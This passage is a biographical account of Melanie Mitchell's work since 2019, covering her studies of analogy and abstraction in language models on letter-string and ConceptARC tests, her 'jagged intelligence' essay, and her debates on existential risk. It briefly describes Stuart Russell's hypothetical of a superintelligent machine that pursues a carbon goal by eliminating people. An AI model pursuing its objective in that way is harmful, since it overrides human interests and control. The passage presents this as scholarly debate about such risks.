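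This was a reasonable answer, at least in 2019, to the fear that machines were about to overtake people. It is a weaker answer to Hofstadter's deeper worry, because he was upset that Cope's program could compose as well as it did without understanding music.

Reviews of *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) were mostly warm. The programmer Peter Kassan, a sceptic about AI forecasts, ranked it above the many other AI books he had looked at. His review in *Skeptic* was titled *Ten Years Away* and subtitled "and Always Will Be". In 2024 the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* each named the book one of the five best on AI.

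The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer, Barbara Spindel, accepted that general AI was a long way off but suspected that not everyone would welcome the aim of Mitchell's own research. Mitchell reassures readers that machines lack common sense, then says how much she would like to help give it to them. She partly answered this concern in her 2018 essay, where she wrote that companies were already using systems without common sense in the real world, and that this was dangerous too.

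## Return to the Santa Fe Institute: tests of AI models, views on AI risk and present role, since 2019

Mitchell returned to SFI in stages. She became co-chair of its Science Board in 2019, while still at Portland State, and her SFI professorship began in 2020, according to her CV. According to a biography for Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado, she was on leave from Portland State and held the title Davis Professor of Complexity. She was also the first member of SFI's Fractal Faculty, a group of researchers who split their time between SFI and another institution.

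Mitchell has held her present title, James B. Alley Jr. Professor, since at least April 2026, when her SFI profile listed it. Many biographies are out of date, including hers on the Munk Debates site.

### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

Since her return, Mitchell has mostly studied whether AI models can make analogies and form abstractions. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, matched or beat 57 undergraduates on most of the types of analogy problem tested. Some of the problems were letter-string puzzles much like Copycat's. The psychologists concluded that the model had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being specifically trained to do so.

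Another possibility was that GPT-3 had seen a lot of text about the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by changing the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did so on a larger scale. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with other symbols. For example, b and u might trade places, so that the alphabet begins a, u, c, d. The solver might then have to work out what ijkl changes to if aucd changes to auce. The solver always saw the new alphabet, and the problems required the same reasoning as before.

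Lewis and Mitchell gave these puzzles to 263 people and three GPT models. Some puzzles included up to three complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed target string. The table shows the fraction answered correctly, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

| Solver | No complications | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.754 | 0.358 | 0.317 | 0.260 |
| GPT-3 | 0.488 | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.160 |
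| GPT-3.5 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.452 | 0.271 | 0.219 | 0.195 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the normal one, but the models did much worse with the strange one. The harder puzzles are less informative because both people and models did badly on them.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of these results in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, arguing that the models were failing at counting. To use a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to work out each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at that. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, it used code to look up positions without being told to, and did about as well as people. Its mistakes were also fairly similar to people's,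 with 46% following a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

The reply shows that the letter-string failures were not good evidence of a general inability to make analogies, but it doesn't quite show that trouble with counting caused them. Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code could reason at length first, which may itself have helped. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a new alphabet.

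The results of a second experiment in Lewis and Mitchell's paper are harder to explain by trouble with counting. Webb and his colleagues had invented a test in which the solver fills in the missing corner of a three-by-three grid of digits. GPT-4 scored 81% on it, and people scored 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random position, people scored 77% and GPT-4 fell to 48%, although in a separate check it identified the blank's position every time. This drop would be surprising if GPT-4 had grasped the pattern. All the models tested predate "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which Lewis and Mitchell left for later work.

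### ConceptARC and the rules behind right answers

Mitchell's other main line of experiments uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell worried in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) that ARC might be too hard to be useful. Their own set, ConceptARC, groups easier puzzles under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tests, so that a solver has to use the same idea in many settings.

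Models soon caught up on the original ARC. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% on one of its test sets at high effort. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether such models were solving the puzzles in the way Chollet had intended. (Mitchell is the senior author. The study first appeared in October 2025 under another title, and it is one of her two papers at the 2026 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research.)

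The group gave ConceptARC to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each for its rule in words as well as its answer. The models saw the grids either as tables of numbers, one number per colour, or as images. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The percentages of correct grids were:

| Solver | Numbers | Numbers, with code | Images | Images, with code |
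|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

The researchers then read the rules and sorted them into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number standing for each colour, and removed the first two. The rule fitted every example, but the colour numbers were arbitrary and the answer was wrong.

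When o3 worked from numbers with code available, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19% or so of the rules people gave. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, people would roughly match o3. People also worked from pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts when given tables of numbers. Beger and colleagues accept this, but say they are challenging the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction. The evidence against that inference is good.

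With images, by contrast, the scores understated how often models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40% of the tests but produced the right grid for only 29%, partly because models misjudged the size of the grid.

### Using a rule in five ways

Mitchell's second NeurIPS 2026 paper looks at what a model can do with a rule once it has found it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took the 400 public training puzzles from ARC and set five new tasks for each. The model had to:

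- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the original puzzles but passed all five new tasks on only 47%, 58% and 38% of them, respectively. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 solved only 63% of the originals but passed all five tasks on 39%, about the same as Claude. On 50 new puzzles that the group made by hand, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

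These drops are less dramatic than they look, because a solver that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The group checked for this effect with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials with one task repeated five times. Varying the tasks therefore reveals some additional failures, but much of the problem is unreliability. The study also has no proper human comparison, so it is unknown how often people would pass all five tasks. For the new puzzles, two or three team members tried the ordinary version, and the group kept a puzzle if at least one of them got it right.

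Beger and colleagues also emphasize that models' answers contradict rules the models have correctly written down. When a model's program was right but its answer to another task was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Some of this disagreement is nearly automatic, since a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer. But the result does rule out the explanation that the models were faithfully applying a slightly different rule.

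In a November 2026 study, another team, which included Beger and Yi, examined models' internal representations as well as their answers. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. The best of the openly downloadable models they tried got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The best model was weakest on "count", at 33%, which fits Webb and colleagues' suspicion about counting. The models' internal representations of the puzzles fell into clear groups, based more on what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, than on ideas like "inside and outside". Mondorf and colleagues take this as evidence of stable abstractions, though at a different level from the concepts behind ConceptARC.

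In a 2021 review of research on abstraction and analogy, Mitchell wrote that no AI system was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. This was reasonable then, but it doesn't describe AI in late 2026. o3 stated the intended rule for most of the ConceptARC tasks it answered correctly, newer models solve nearly all of the original ARC, and AI systems have helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Her group's results now support the narrower claim that models miss the intended abstraction more often than people do, and that a model that can use a rule in one way may fail to use it in another.

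### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's own description has moved in this direction. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she credits AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and real contributions to biology, weather forecasting and drug design. She adopts the term "jagged" because they excel at some problems and fail at others that look similar. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy picking kiwis, from a study by Apple researchers. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as that five of the kiwis were rather small, made models much more likely to get such problems wrong.

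She thinks the cause lies in how the models learn. They start from text alone, while people have bodies, seek out information and care what happens to them. In a March 2026 interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she called herself agnostic on whether intelligence needs a body, a less certain position than the essay might suggest. She was more confident that dealing with novelty takes something like a "world model", an internal picture of how things work, and that language models did not yet have that capacity.

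She also criticises how AI models are tested. A benchmark's questions may have been in a model's training data, or the model may answer them correctly for the wrong reason, as the animal-photo network in her 2019 book did. She also argues that benchmarks measure separate tasks, whereas most jobs require people to connect tasks and adapt to change. These are sound reasons to distrust a score on its own. They are weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026, because the failures she describes come from older systems. Her example of memorised programming questions concerns GPT-4, and the Apple work is from 2025 at the latest.

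In *Six Principles for Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in AI Models* (2026), Mitchell proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which, like AI models, can't explain their thinking. The first principle, in her newsletter post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, is to watch for one's own tendency to see human thought where there may be none. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an August podcast interview, discusses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. It took controlled experiments to find out that he was picking up cues from the people asking the questions. Her own studies apply the same approach to AI by changing the alphabet, moving the blank or asking for the rule, to see whether a model still shows the ability.

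### Existential risk and present harms

In autumn 2019, Mitchell set out her doubts about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, in a *New York Times* essay titled "We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'" She was answering the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* had just come out. Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and does so by getting rid of people. Mitchell found this incoherent because the machine would have to surpass people in every field and still lack the common sense to see what they wanted. She doubted that intelligence can be separated from common sense, emotions and values, and thought such speculation was a poor basis for policy.

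Russell had already answered a similar argument, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his book. He wrote that a machine may understand perfectly well that its plan causes problems for people, but if its objective leaves those people out, it has no reason to avoid them. This seems right as far as it goes, because knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it too. Mitchell could still say that goals and understanding develop together in any real mind, but her later work makes that harder to maintain. If a system can win mathematics medals and still fail at a children's word problem, then abilities that go together in people can occur separately in machines, and human values might be missing too. But this unevenness supports her other objection, that talk of "superintelligence" treats intelligence as a single quantity.

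In June 2023 Mitchell took part in the Munk Debate in Toronto on the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat. She and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Audience support for the resolution fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it, so Mitchell and LeCun won under the rules, which reward the side that changes more minds.

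That spring she had also examined a widely repeated claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. Communications of the ACM traces the claim to a 2022 survey, and Mitchell pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question. Her criticism of the headline was fair, but in a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51% still gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

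She remained sceptical in 2026, telling Riley that science fiction has primed people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should, and that politicians were making policy on the word of people who call AI systems sentient, devious and scheming. In the Yale Review essay she prefers to see AI as a "cultural and social technology", like writing, libraries or markets. She writes that people who see AI as a tool might regulate it like medical devices or cars, while those who see it as an agent that could "go rogue" will want more aggressive measures, such as limits on computing power. Regulating AI like medical devices could still be strict, since many of them need official approval before sale.

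Misplaced trust in AI was Mitchell's main worry in 2018, and it was the first harm she raised with Riley, crediting the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum with seeing it decades ago. In her view, people treat AI systems as human, trust them too much and give up control to them "in very harmful ways". She also worries that people are handing over too much of their own thinking, and she noted that concern about military uses has returned. Her fear about giving up control is closer to her opponents' position than it appeared in debate. Those who warn of catastrophe also worry about people handing important decisions to systems they don't understand, and they disagree with her mainly about how far this could go.

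### Honours and current roles

Mitchell has received four major awards since her return. The International Conference on Complex Systems gave her its Herbert A. Simon Award in 2020, and the University of California, Merced, named her its Distinguished Cognitive Scientist in 2022. She received the Complex Systems Society's Senior Scientific Award in 2023. In October 2025 she won an Eric and Wendy Schmidt Award for Excellence in Science Communications from the US National Academies. According to the Santa Fe Institute, she was one of 24 winners from more than 700 applicants and took the top prize for later-career research scientists.

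She now does much of that public work in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, which she started in 2023 and has over 58,000 subscribers. She has also written a series of columns on AI for *Science*, and in 2024 she co-hosted a six-part SFI podcast, *The Nature of Intelligence*, with Abha Eli Phoboo.

She stepped down as co-chair of SFI's Science Board in 2025 but still sits on its Science Steering Committee. That year she joined the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. She is also part of ARIA, a research institute on AI assistants led by Ellie Pavlick and funded by the National Science Foundation. About $800,000 of its 2025–2030 grant goes to Mitchell's work. "Illusions of Abstraction in Contemporary AI", an article she wrote with SFI colleagues,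 is due in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In July 2027 she will give a keynote lecture at the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference in Bilbao.
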